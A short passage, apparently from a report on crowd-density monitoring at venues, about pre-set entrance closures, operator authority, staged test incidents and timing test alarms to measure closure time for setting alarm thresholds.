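A venue can shorten the delay by deciding in advance which reading closes which entrance, and by giving the person at the screen the authority to order the closure. It also needs somewhere for the people outside to go, or the crush may move to the other side of the gate. The Comité d'évaluation wanted operators to stage incidents such as intrusions to test whether the software detected them. For density, staff can trigger a test alarm during an ordinary event and time how long the entrance takes to close.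 That time is the T in the formula, and the alarm level can't be set reliably without it.
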